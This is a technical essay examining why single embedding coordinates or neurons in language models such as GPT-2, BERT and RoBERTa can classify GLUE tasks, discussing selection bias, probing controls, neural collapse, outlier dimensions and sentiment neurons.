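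That figure applies to a single run, and the published scores are averages over four. In six of the 40 combinations of model and task, GPT-2 on SST-2 among them, the "best" coordinate has a lower score than the principal outlier dimension. This couldn't happen if Rudman and colleagues had taken the highest validation score in each run and then averaged (assuming that both sets of figures come from the same runs). That leaves two likely procedures:

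- They may have averaged each coordinate's validation accuracy over the four runs before picking the highest. If a coordinate's luck in one run is unrelated to its luck in the next, the standard deviation halves and the best useless coordinate scores about 55%. All four runs start from the same pre-trained weights, however, so some luck may repeat, which would push the figure back towards 59% or 60%.
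- They may have picked the coordinate on the training data, in which case the validation score has no selection bias.

Correlation between coordinates lowers the best score expected from luck. Two coordinates that rise and fall together give nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little to the chance of a lucky result. The best of 768 coordinates would score about 57% by luck in a single run if they behaved like 50 independent ones, and about 55% if they behaved like ten.

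Chance is enough to explain the best RTE coordinates of DistilBERT (55.69%), Pythia-70M (55.59%) and Pythia-160M (55.32%). Their variances are unremarkable, between the 19th and 38th percentiles, as expected if they scored best by chance. Chance could also explain Pythia-410M's 60.94%, since the best coordinate would score about 64% on 128 predictions even if none were informative. GPT-2's 60.29% and BERT's 61.73% are borderline, although GPT-2's principal outlier dimension, which can be found without labels, scored nearly as well. ALBERT's 67.68% and RoBERTa's 79.69% are too high to explain by chance.

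Luck adds very little to the score on the larger tasks. The best of 768 coordinates unrelated to the label would score about 55% on SST-2 and 52% on QNLI. A score of 90% on SST-2 is more than 23 standard deviations above chance.

Small samples and picking the best coordinate could also explain the seven cases in which a single coordinate beats the full model, all of which are on RTE or in Pythia-410M. The coordinate wins by at most 11 answers out of 1,108, or by at most five out of 128 where the smaller sample seems to apply. No coordinate beats the full model in cases with thousands of validation examples and no sign of a reduced sample.

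Holte's experiment shows how much choosing the best attribute on test data can raise a score. 1R chooses its attribute on training data. Holte also recorded 1R*, the highest test accuracy among all the one-attribute rules that beat majority guessing in training, and called it a "rather optimistic upper bound". On average, 1R* was 3.6 points higher than 1R's test accuracy. It raised the score from 71.5% to 87.4% on a dataset of 57 examples, but didn't raise it at all on the largest dataset, which had 8,124. Part of the difference may be real, because 1R can miss a better attribute, but the lack of any increase on the largest dataset is what we would expect if the difference came from luck.

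### The fixed grid of cut-offs

The fixed steps of 0.5 between cut-offs are small enough for GPT-2's principal outlier dimension, whose values are widely spread. But on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.25, the first cut-off on either side of the mean is two standard deviations away.

This matters most when one class is more common, because the best cut-off is then usually some distance from the mean. For example, if MRPC's two classes follow bell curves of equal width on a coordinate, with centres 1.5 of their standard deviations apart, the ideal cut-off gives about 80% accuracy. If the coordinate's overall standard deviation is 0.5, the best cut-off on the grid gives 79%. If it is 0.25, the best cut-off on the grid is the mean, which gives only 73%. The coordinate with the larger variance scores higher even though both carry the same information about the label.

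The grid could therefore exaggerate the link between variance and accuracy, especially on MRPC and QQP. The size of this effect depends on how many coordinates have a standard deviation well below 0.5, which the paper doesn't report. In fine-tuned BERT, the largest variance, 4.87, belongs to an outlier dimension, so the average variance is at most a fifth of that, about 0.97. A coordinate with that variance would lose less than a point in this example. The grid matters less on balanced tasks, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the strong correlation on QNLI.

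### A sound protocol

Repeating the experiment requires separate examples for fitting the cut-offs, choosing the coordinate and measuring the final accuracy. GLUE doesn't publish labels for its test sets, so *EmbBERT* (2025) and many other studies test on the validation set. A researcher who does the same should set aside part of the training set for the first two steps before fine-tuning. A model may separate the sentences it was trained on more cleanly than new ones, which could lead to a poor cut-off.

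RTE has few examples to hold out. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* splits its validation set in half, with 139 pairs for selection and 139 for testing, but this raises the standard error at 60% accuracy to more than four points. Repeating the whole procedure with different random splits would help, and Holte used 25 such splits for each dataset.

Candidate cut-offs should be based on each coordinate's own values. Placing one at every percentile from the 1st to the 99th gives each coordinate 99 useful cut-offs, whatever its scale. A rule with many small intervals risks overfitting much more than a single cut-off does. Holte limited this risk in his 1R classifier by requiring nearly every interval to contain more than a minimum number of examples from the same class, usually six. *The development of Holte's 1R classifier* (Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten, 1995) further examines how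 1R forms these intervals.

The final report should give the gain over always guessing the most common class. It should also give a confidence interval for the gap between the coordinate and the full model, with both scored on the same examples. Several controls can then test where the score comes from.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the search. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for its probes and averaged the results. The control measures selection bias only if each repeat chooses the best coordinate again. A few hundred repeats would show how high the best coordinate can score by chance. This is better than the estimate of 59% to 60% because it keeps the embeddings the same and so accounts for the real correlations between coordinates.

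A probe may also do well because it has learned the task itself from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a control task that gives every distinct word a random but fixed label. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. They studied ELMo, an older model that computes a vector for each word, and measured selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For identifying parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A threshold rule can memorise much less than either, because even 768 coordinates, 201 cut-offs and two possible sides give only 308,736 possible rules.

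Hewitt and Liang's labels don't transfer directly to whole sentences. Most sentences don't recur in new text the way words do, so a random label for each sentence would be impossible to predict on held-out data. A sentence-level control needs some property that recurs, such as length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in a chain of reasoning in a similar way. One control gives all the model's internal states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For GLUE, a researcher could group sentences by length and shuffle the labels within each group. If the coordinate predicted the shuffled labels almost as well as the real ones, most of its score would come from length.

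Researchers disagree about what selectivity proves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task. Its own prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another of the paper's tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The objection is strong for word-based controls, since a word's vector usually does contain the word's identity. It is weaker for shuffled labels, which are unrelated to the text.

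An untrained network provides another baseline. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word vectors as input, compared with 97.2% from ELMo's first trained layer, so the high accuracy depended little on what the upper layers had learned. The equivalent test for the GLUE experiment is to run the search on a transformer with random weights. A high score would suggest that the search had found something easy to read from the input.

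The last control is to apply the same random rotation to every embedding and search the rotated coordinates for the best one. The rotation mixes the original coordinates but doesn't change the accuracy of the best linear classifier. If the best single-coordinate score falls sharply, the label is aligned with the model's original axes.

Accuracy might not fall much after rotation in a model like GPT-2, where a few coordinates have enormous variances. Suppose one coordinate is 92% accurate, holds half of the embedding's total variance, and is the only one that carries the label. If the values follow a bell curve, a typical rotated coordinate would still be about 76% accurate, or about 89% if the original coordinate held nine tenths of the variance. Almost any direction would then classify well, and the high score would show that one coordinate dominates the embedding.

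## Why would training put the answer on a single coordinate?

Fine-tuning pushes the embeddings of the two classes apart. If it pushes them far enough, even a coordinate with only a small share of the separation can separate the classes, and that coordinate's variance grows at the same time. This can explain why most of the fine-tuned models have at least one accurate coordinate, but not why GPT-2's label ends up on a coordinate that already had an enormous variance before fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have directly tested the existing hypotheses about that.

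### Separating the classes adds variance

Suppose the two classes are equally common. Within each class, a coordinate's values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two class averages are a distance Δ apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages. The rule then misclassifies an example only when its value strays more than Δ/2 from its class average towards the other class, so

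accuracy = Φ(Δ / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The coordinate's variance over all examples has two parts. Values vary by σ² within each class, and each class average lies Δ/2 from the overall mean, which adds Δ²/4:

total variance = σ² + Δ²/4.

| Gap between class averages | Accuracy | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00σ² |
| σ | 69% | 1.25σ² |
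| 2σ | 84% | 2.00σ² |
| 2.8σ | 92% | 2.96σ² |
| 4σ | 98% | 5.00σ² |

If every coordinate has the same σ, ranking the coordinates by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A coordinate with 92% accuracy has about three times the variance of one that is unrelated to the label. (With unbalanced classes the effect is slightly weaker. On MRPC, the gap adds 0.22Δ² instead of 0.25Δ².)

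When coordinates have unequal noise, a higher variance no longer implies a higher accuracy. A coordinate with a gap of 2.8 and a σ of 1 has a variance of 2.96 and is 92% accurate. Another with the same gap but a σ of 3 has a variance of 10.96 and is only 68% accurate. An experimenter who picks the coordinate with the largest variance would pick the worse one, and this seems to happen in BERT and RoBERTa.

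The formulas also give the share of a coordinate's variance that comes from the label. This share is z²/(1 + z²), where z = Δ/2σ. For GPT-2's principal outlier dimension on SST-2, an accuracy of 91.69% implies a share of about 66%. For BERT's on QNLI, 69.69% implies only 21%, so most of the variance on that coordinate must come from something else.

BERT's best coordinate on QNLI doesn't fit the bell-curve model. It is an outlier dimension, with at least five times the average variance, and it classifies with 89.7% accuracy. If it had the same noise as other coordinates, that accuracy would correspond to a variance of only 2.6σ². Either this coordinate is unusually noisy, or its values don't form two overlapping bell curves.

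### How fine-tuning widens the gap

Take an embedding h, a linear head that reads the direction w, and a label y that is 0 or 1. If the model gives class 1 the probability p, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to h is (p − y)w. A small downhill step of size η therefore moves the embedding by

η(y − p)w.

Each gradient step moves class 1 embeddings along the head's weight vector w and class 0 embeddings the opposite way, with each coordinate moving in proportion to its weight in w. The step also changes w by η(y − p)h for each example, which turns w towards directions in which the classes already differ. The next step separates the embeddings further along those directions.

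The push weakens as the model assigns more probability to the correct label, but it never reaches zero. An example whose correct label already has 90% probability still gets a tenth of the maximum push. Training therefore keeps widening the gap even after the training examples are on the correct side.

In a real network, training changes the weights and can't move each embedding independently. The unconstrained features model is a simplification in which each embedding can move independently. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) note the criticism that embeddings in this model don't move as they do in real training, but prove that the best solutions of very deep transformers, trained with a penalty on large weights, approach the best solutions of such a model.

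### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in image classifiers that they called neural collapse. It appears when training continues long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on the training data. The last-layer vectors of each class contract towards their average. These class averages spread out until the angles between them are as large as possible, and the head's weight vectors line up with them.

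When collapse is complete, all training examples in a class have the same activations, so two classes leave only two points. Any coordinate on which the points differ, however slightly, then separates the training examples perfectly. A perfect score from one coordinate would therefore be unremarkable in a fully collapsed network, since nearly all 768 coordinates would get one.

### A random direction among 768 coordinates

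One coordinate can work well long before collapse is complete. Suppose the embeddings form two clusters in 768 dimensions, and the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The cluster centres are D·σ apart, and the line between them points in a random direction.

As before, a typical coordinate gets about 0.036 of this gap, and the largest share is usually about 0.12. The best coordinate therefore identifies the cluster with about Φ(0.06D) accuracy.

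| D | Best direction | Typical coordinate | Best coordinate | Coordinates at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 92% | 52% | 57% | 0 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 57% | 73% | 0 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 88% | usually 0 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 71% | 96% | about 14 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 76% | 99% | about 58 |

The first row repeats the earlier estimate for a model whose classes barely separate. At D = 30, the best coordinate identifies the cluster 96% of the time, although nothing about that coordinate is special. If we rotated the axes at random, a different coordinate would be best, with about the same accuracy, so the rotation control described earlier would show no sharp drop.

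The count of 14 good coordinates is close to the 17 estimated earlier from Fukuhata and Kano's experiments on BERT. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that BERT's good coordinates could come from a wide gap in an arbitrary direction.

The same model can even produce outlier dimensions. As D grows, a coordinate's variance comes to depend almost entirely on its squared share of the gap, and about 19 of the 768 coordinates end up with more than five times the average variance. But different random directions would produce different outliers, and BERT and DistilBERT have the same four most frequent outliers, so the direction of the gap can't be completely random in these models.

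### One coordinate can repeat the model's mistakes

At D = 30, a threshold along the line between the clusters would separate them almost perfectly. If such a model is only 92% accurate on new sentences, the network must have placed the other 8% in the wrong cluster, because noise can't explain the errors.

If 80 of 1,000 reviews were in the wrong cluster, a coordinate that identified the cluster perfectly would label the other 920 correctly and get the same 80 wrong as the full model, so both would have 92% accuracy. If the coordinate matched the model's answer on only 96% of reviews, with the mismatches spread evenly, its accuracy would be about 89%.

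Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, define two forms of collapse on new examples. In "weak test collapse", each new example lands on one of the class points, possibly the wrong one. In "strong test collapse", it lands on the point of the class an ideal classifier would choose. They consider the strong version impossible in practice, since it would have to hold even for a network trained on ten examples. The weak version is logically possible, and they show how to produce it artificially by adding layers that replace the last-layer vector with a code for the network's decision.

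Comparing the coordinate's labels with the model's predictions would test the cluster explanation. On SST-2, the full GPT-2 model and a threshold on its principal outlier dimension each misclassify about 8% of sentences. If their errors were unrelated, their labels would match on about 85% of sentences. If the coordinate repeats the model's answer, their labels should match on nearly all sentences.

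The sentences the model gets wrong, about 72 of the 872 in the validation set, are the best test of whether a coordinate repeats the model's answer. A coordinate whose errors were unrelated to the model's would label about 66 of them correctly, while one that repeated the model's answer would get almost none right. Rudman and colleagues published accuracies but no agreement rates, so this test still needs to be done. It requires only the stored embeddings and predictions.

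### How far fine-tuned language models collapse

There is little direct evidence of neural collapse in fine-tuned language models. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments and on the three-class task MultiNLI. They measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, which falls to zero under complete collapse. This measure dropped during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

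This makes complete collapse unlikely but is little evidence for or against a gap of D = 30. With two classes and round noise, their measure equals 2/D², which is 0.26 at D = 2.8 and 0.002 at D = 30. A curve could level off near either value, but only the second would produce a good coordinate. Hill and colleagues also probably measured the vectors of every token instead of the sentence embedding, since they list 168,960 numbers per comment, which is 220 × 768.

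Whether classes look collapsed depends on the measure. Hui and colleagues divide the total variance within classes by the variance between class averages. In the round-noise example at D = 30, this ratio is 768/225, or 3.4, which looks far from collapse, yet one coordinate still identifies the cluster 96% of the time.

Any measure that groups new examples by their true labels also counts misclassified examples as spread within a class. If every new sentence landed exactly on one of two points, with 8% on the wrong one, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation would still be 0.42. Grouping the sentences by the model's predicted label would reduce it to zero.

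In image classifiers, Hui and colleagues found collapse on the training data in many settings, but neither kind of collapse on test data. Larger training sets increased collapse on test data and reduced it on training data. Researchers interviewed in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) had also seen collapse on test data, though it developed much more slowly than on training data.

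The theory gives more reason to expect collapse. Súkeník and colleagues' proof covers transformers, and their experiments on image and language data show more collapse as depth increases. But the proof assumes balanced classes and describes the best possible solution, which a short fine-tuning run may never approach. Rudman and colleagues trained their models for only two to five passes through the data. *Linguistic Collapse*, by Wu and Papyan, reports that properties of neural collapse developed in word-prediction models as the models got larger and trained for longer. That doesn't tell us how far a small model collapses when fine-tuned to classify reviews.

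GPT-2's variances give some indirect evidence of a wide gap between the values the coordinate takes for the model's two answers. The largest variance rises from about 619 to 3,512 during fine-tuning. If noise still contributed 619 and the separation between the two answers contributed the other 2,893, half the gap would be about 54, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 25. A threshold on the coordinate would then match the model's answer on about 98% of sentences. This is only a rough prediction, because the published variances are averages over five tasks and fine-tuning may also have changed the noise.

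### What outlier dimensions do before fine-tuning

A wide gap explains why some coordinate works, but not why the same few coordinates keep appearing. For that, we need to know what made them unusual.

The main explanation is that some tokens are far more common than others in the pre-training text. Rudman and colleagues cite Puccetti and colleagues (2022), among others, for the view that this imbalance causes outlier dimensions to form. Common tokens have much larger values on these dimensions than rare ones. According to Macocco and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues found this relationship in BERT's hidden layers, but it weakened in later layers. This finding is therefore better evidence about where outlier dimensions come from than about what they do in the last layer.

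To score a possible next word, a language model multiplies each coordinate of the last-layer vector by that word's weight for the coordinate and adds up the results. Macocco and colleagues found that common words tend to have particularly large weights on many of the outlier dimensions, so extreme values there raise those words' scores. In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates combined to the scores of the words they boost.

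When Macocco and colleagues set all but those 36 coordinates to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally. Its most frequent prediction was "the". In ordinary use, the other coordinates can outweigh this tendency when a rarer word fits the context.

Three of the eight models Macocco and colleagues studied deviate from this pattern, and in two of those the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores of the words they supposedly favour. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicted common words more often without its outlier dimensions, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues found in decoders. Both results may be right, because the two groups used different models and different definitions of an outlier.

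None of this involves sentiment or paraphrase. But fine-tuning for classification swaps the word-scoring layer for a classification head. The loss no longer depends on the next word, so training can change the values on these dimensions even if that would make word predictions worse.

In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared LLaMA2 and Mistral models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and found extreme activations in almost the same places. These activations are a different phenomenon from the dimensions discussed here, so they do not show that those dimensions survive fine-tuning. The extreme activations exceed the average magnitude by a factor of a thousand, occur mostly on the first token or on tokens such as full stops, and fade in the final layers. An and colleagues attribute them to attention, because they disappeared when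 GPT-2 was trained with an added factor that let it scale down attention's output. Macocco and colleagues applied An and colleagues' criterion to the last layers of the models they studied and found no such activations.

The case for persistence in the last layer therefore rests on Rudman and colleagues' counts, which support it best in GPT-2.

### Why the label might land on an outlier dimension

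Just before GPT-2 produces its final embedding, a normalisation layer multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, or gain. A large gain on one coordinate could make training separate the classes faster along it.

Write rᵢ for a coordinate's value before the multiplication and gᵢ for its gain, so that hᵢ = gᵢrᵢ (ignoring the constant that the layer also adds). If training could move rᵢ freely, a gradient step would change it by η(y − p)gᵢwᵢ. The multiplication then applies the gain a second time, so the final value changes by

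η(y − p)gᵢ²wᵢ.

If two coordinates have equal weights in the head and equal noise before they are multiplied by gains of 1 and 5, the gap between the classes grows 25 times as fast on the second. The second coordinate's noise is also five times as wide, so its gap grows only five times as fast relative to the noise. By the time the first coordinate is 60% accurate, the second is 90% accurate and has about 60 times the variance. In this example, the coordinate with the larger variance is also the better classifier. In GPT-2, the coordinate with the largest variance is nearly the best classifier.

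Some evidence fits this account. Macocco and colleagues found signs that large gains in the last normalisation layer help produce extreme values on outlier dimensions, and An and colleagues cite earlier work that found extreme weights in GPT-2's normalisation layers. Rudman and colleagues report that fine-tuning increases the variance of GPT-2's outlier dimensions but lowers their average value. This could happen if training moves the two classes away from a large value they used to share.

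The calculation treats the embeddings as free variables and starts with equal noise and equal head weights. Nobody seems to have tracked whether the gap on GPT-2's outlier dimensions grows faster during fine-tuning than the gap on other coordinates.

### Adam and the model's axes

Pre-training singles out individual coordinates even though a rotated network could compute nearly the same function. A model has a privileged basis when its axes behave differently from arbitrary directions. Elhage and colleagues (2023) discussed the Adam optimizer as a possible cause of a privileged basis, and Caples and colleagues later argued that it is responsible.

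Adam divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. This makes Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes.

Rotating the axes changes the direction of Adam's first step, but not that of plain gradient descent. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves along that direction, while Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent makes the same move as before. Adam now moves along (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates, instead of along (1, 1) as before, because its step in the new coordinates is along (1, 0).

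This could explain how pre-training comes to treat some coordinates differently, but not why fine-tuning would later encode a sentiment label in one of them. Adam may even spread the label over many coordinates during fine-tuning, because its first step changes every weight in the head by about the same amount. If a gap were spread equally over all 768 coordinates, each would have the "typical" accuracy in the earlier table, only 71% at D = 30, and none would stand out.

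Adam would also remove much of the advantage of a large gain. It adjusts for the size of each gradient, so rᵢ moves about as far whether the gain is 1 or 5. The gain then scales the gap and the noise equally, which leaves the accuracy unchanged. This is a simplification, because Adam averages over many steps and the layers interact. Rudman and colleagues don't name their optimizer, but Adam and its variants are the usual choice for fine-tuning transformers. If they used Adam, the gain explanation is weaker.

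### Encouraging uneven variance

If separating the classes concentrates variance in a few directions, forcing the variance to be uniform should make classification harder. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) tested this with I-STAR, a method that adds a term to the training loss that can reward either more or less uniform variance in the token vectors of all layers.

They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. Rewarding less uniform variance raised the average score in 21 of the 27 model-task combinations, left one unchanged and lowered five (using exact match as the score for the question-answering task). The largest gains were about 1.2 points, including ALBERT's rise from 71.34% to 72.56% on RTE. The largest loss was DistilBERT's fall from 87.40% to 86.25% on QNLI.

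Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. The method also has two extra settings, and tuning them gave more chances to find a good configuration than ordinary fine-tuning had. A more persuasive result is that the opposite change, rewarding uniform variance, tended to reduce performance.

Rudman and Eickhoff explain this with a mathematical argument by Mickus and colleagues (2024) that uniform variance is incompatible with clustering. In the two-cluster example with D = 30, the variance along the line between the clusters is 226 times the variance in any other direction. Making the variances equal would require moving the clusters back together or adding an enormous amount of noise.

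I-STAR measures how evenly the variance is spread over the directions in which the vectors vary most. Rotating every vector in the same way would leave this measure unchanged, so it doesn't favour single coordinates. The experiment supports the idea that classification benefits from a few dominant directions, but it can't explain why one of them would line up with a coordinate.

### Why GPT-2 and ALBERT differ from BERT and Pythia-70M

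An explanation has to cover why the highest-variance coordinate succeeds in some models and fails in others. The design of the classification head may explain this. If the head is applied directly to the embedding, training has to separate the classes along a single direction of that embedding, whereas an extra layer in between can combine several directions first.

Rudman and colleagues don't specify their classification heads. In the Hugging Face library, the standard classifiers for GPT-2 and the Pythia models have a linear head. Those for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa have an extra layer with the tanh function, and DistilBERT's has one with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The table compares this difference with two others, and its last column shows where Rudman and colleagues judge that the method succeeds.

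| Model | Extra layer in the standard head | Largest variance before fine-tuning | Passes through the data | Highest-variance coordinate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 619.18 | 3 | yes |
| Pythia-160M | no | 32.71 | 4 | yes |
| Pythia-70M | no | 13.49 | 4 | no |
| Pythia-410M | no | 12.15 | 4 | yes |
| ALBERT | yes | 3.74 | 3 | yes |
| BERT | yes | 0.10 | 2 | no |
| DistilBERT | yes | 0.04 | 5 | no |
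| RoBERTa | yes | 0.02 | 3 | no |

The explanation based on the head is consistent with the results for six of the eight models. The exceptions are ALBERT, which succeeds despite having the extra layer, and Pythia-70M, which fails despite lacking one, so the head can't be the whole explanation.

Training settings are a worse explanation for which models succeed. The three Pythia models had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, but only two succeeded. RoBERTa's settings differ from those of GPT-2 and ALBERT only in batch size. Numerical precision doesn't explain the results either, since Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the only two models trained in full precision, had opposite results.

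Variance before fine-tuning fits the results best, with Pythia-70M as the only exception. All four successful models start with a largest variance above 3, and the three encoders that fail start at 0.10 or below. We would expect this if training tends to put the label on coordinates that are already large. But the overall scale of embeddings differs between models, so the ratio of the largest variance to the average would be a fairer comparison. Eight models, three of them from one family, are also too few to rule out coincidence.

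Pythia-70M and BERT fail in different ways, since only BERT has another coordinate that performs nearly as well as the full model. Under the random-direction model, if each model's disagreements with its best coordinate are unrelated to its errors, the SST-2 scores imply a gap between the classes of roughly 15 noise deviations in Pythia-70M and 42 in BERT. Pythia-70M may not separate the classes widely enough for any one coordinate to work. BERT separates them widely, but some other source of variation dominates its largest coordinate.

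Rescaling a coordinate before fine-tuning could test whether its initial size affects how well it classifies afterwards. In BERT, a researcher could multiply one coordinate's gain and added constant in the last normalisation layer by ten, then divide all the head weights applied to it by ten. The model's initial predictions would stay the same, but the coordinate would have 100 times its former variance. If fine-tuning then made it a much better classifier than in an unmodified model, with cut-offs adjusted to its new scale, its initial size would be part of the cause. Repeating the test with Adam and with plain gradient descent would show whether the effect depends on the optimizer. In GPT-2, the researcher could instead shrink the principal outlier dimension before fine-tuning and check whether a different coordinate ends up encoding the label.

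## Do single units also work when the model has not been fine-tuned for the task?

Single units work for some tasks without fine-tuning. One neuron in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews can classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy. Other properties require several neurons, and in one experiment, distinguishing true statements from false ones took about a thousand.

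A frozen model, which keeps its pre-trained weights, is a harder test than a fine-tuned one because it has not been trained to separate the task's labels. If one of its units predicts a label well, that unit must have formed during pre-training. Researchers still need labelled examples to find the unit and set its threshold.

The studies of frozen models mostly tested neurons, and none thresholded a coordinate of a frozen transformer's sentence embedding. The difference matters because the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but not with single coordinates.

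### One sentiment neuron among 4,096

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with one layer of 4,096 neurons to predict the next byte (roughly one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one step at a time and carries information forward in a cell state. The researchers then froze the network, ran other texts through it and used the 4,096 numbers in the final cell state as a summary of each text.

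A logistic regression classifier on these 4,096 numbers recognised sentiment well, and one neuron contributed far more than the rest. On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of this neuron's final values has two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this neuron alone reached 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for the full classifier, a difference of 145 reviews out of the 25,000 in the test set. Luck in picking the best neuron can't explain this score, since the best of 4,096 uninformative neurons would get only about 51% on a test set this large.

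Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value while the network generated reviews. The reviews were positive when the value was 1 and negative when it was −1, though some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences. The researchers suggest that this may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The neuron therefore affects the network's own task of predicting text, but the classification happens outside the network, in a threshold that the researchers added.

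"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" leaves open why sentiment ended up on one neuron. Sentiment helps predict what a reviewer will write next, so training encouraged the network to track it. The recurrent cell also multiplies vectors entry by entry, which may favour storing a property in a single entry.

The network does less well on text unlike its training data. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, accuracy with all 4,096 numbers levelled off after about ten labelled examples and ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier based on short word sequences. On the paraphrase task MRPC, where always answering "yes" would be right about two thirds of the time, all 4,096 numbers gave 75.0% accuracy, so a single neuron was unlikely to do well.

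### Sentiment in the other 4,095 neurons

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used this network's published weights to train new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron. They used four datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST and MR), customer reviews (CR) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). They made their own random splits, so their IMDB figures differ slightly from the originals. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

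| Neurons the classifier could use | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on SST accuracy rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on SST.

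A hundred neurons can classify well together even if each is weak alone. If their noise is equal and independent, combining them makes the gap between the classes ten times as wide relative to the noise. Neurons that are each 55% accurate would then reach about 89.6% together, slightly more than the sentiment neuron's 88.52%.

Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the sentiment neuron does not contain all or most of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. Their results support a weaker claim, that much of this knowledge also exists elsewhere in the network. Taking chance as 50% accuracy, the neuron alone keeps about 98% of the full classifier's gain over chance on IMDB and 92% on SST. Radford and colleagues had written that one number holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains. That is compatible with the weaker claim, because the same information can be in several places.

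Donnelly and Roegiest also found a weakness in using the final state as the summary of a text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, accuracy with all 4,096 neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. With "Terrible" it fell to 72.16%. Averaging the states over the whole text lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences to 88.03%, but the added words did not reduce it further. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to between 50% and 53%. They did not publish the same test for the sentiment neuron alone.

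### Skill neurons in RoBERTa

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) searched RoBERTa for single neurons that could solve a classification task. They froze the model and used prompt tuning, which trains only extra vectors placed in front of the input. They trained 127 of these vectors to make the model fill a blank with a word such as "Positive" or "Negative".

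They then measured the feed-forward neurons at the positions of the trained vectors. RoBERTa is an encoder, so these positions can attend to the sentence that follows them. Each of its 12 layers has 3,072 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 36,864.

Write a(N, p, x) for the activation of neuron N at prompt vector p when the input is sentence x. The cut-off is the average of a(N, p, x) over the training sentences. Acc(N, p) is the share of development sentences that the neuron labels correctly if an activation above the cut-off counts as class 1. Since low activations may equally well indicate class 1, the predictivity is

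Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p)).

Wang and colleagues trained five sets of prompts. For each set they kept the neuron's best score over the 127 prompt vectors, and then they averaged:

Pred(N) = (1/5) × the sum over the five sets of maxₚ Pred(N, p).

For example, a neuron with Acc values of 0.30 and 0.60 at two prompt vectors has predictivities of 0.70 and 0.60, and the higher value, 0.70, is used. This rule is simpler than Rudman and colleagues' rule because the cut-off is always the mean.

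Tasks with three classes need two neurons. For example, Wang and colleagues split tweet sentiment into two binary tasks, positive against negative and neutral against the rest. They took the top neuron for each task and trained a logistic regression on the two activations. The last two columns of the table show top neurons found with a hand-written prompt, which involves no training, and top neurons in a network with random weights.

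| Task | Classes | Prompted model | Top neuron or pair | Same, hand-written prompt | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 83.3 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 2 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 75.1 | 58.0 |
| QNLI | 2 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
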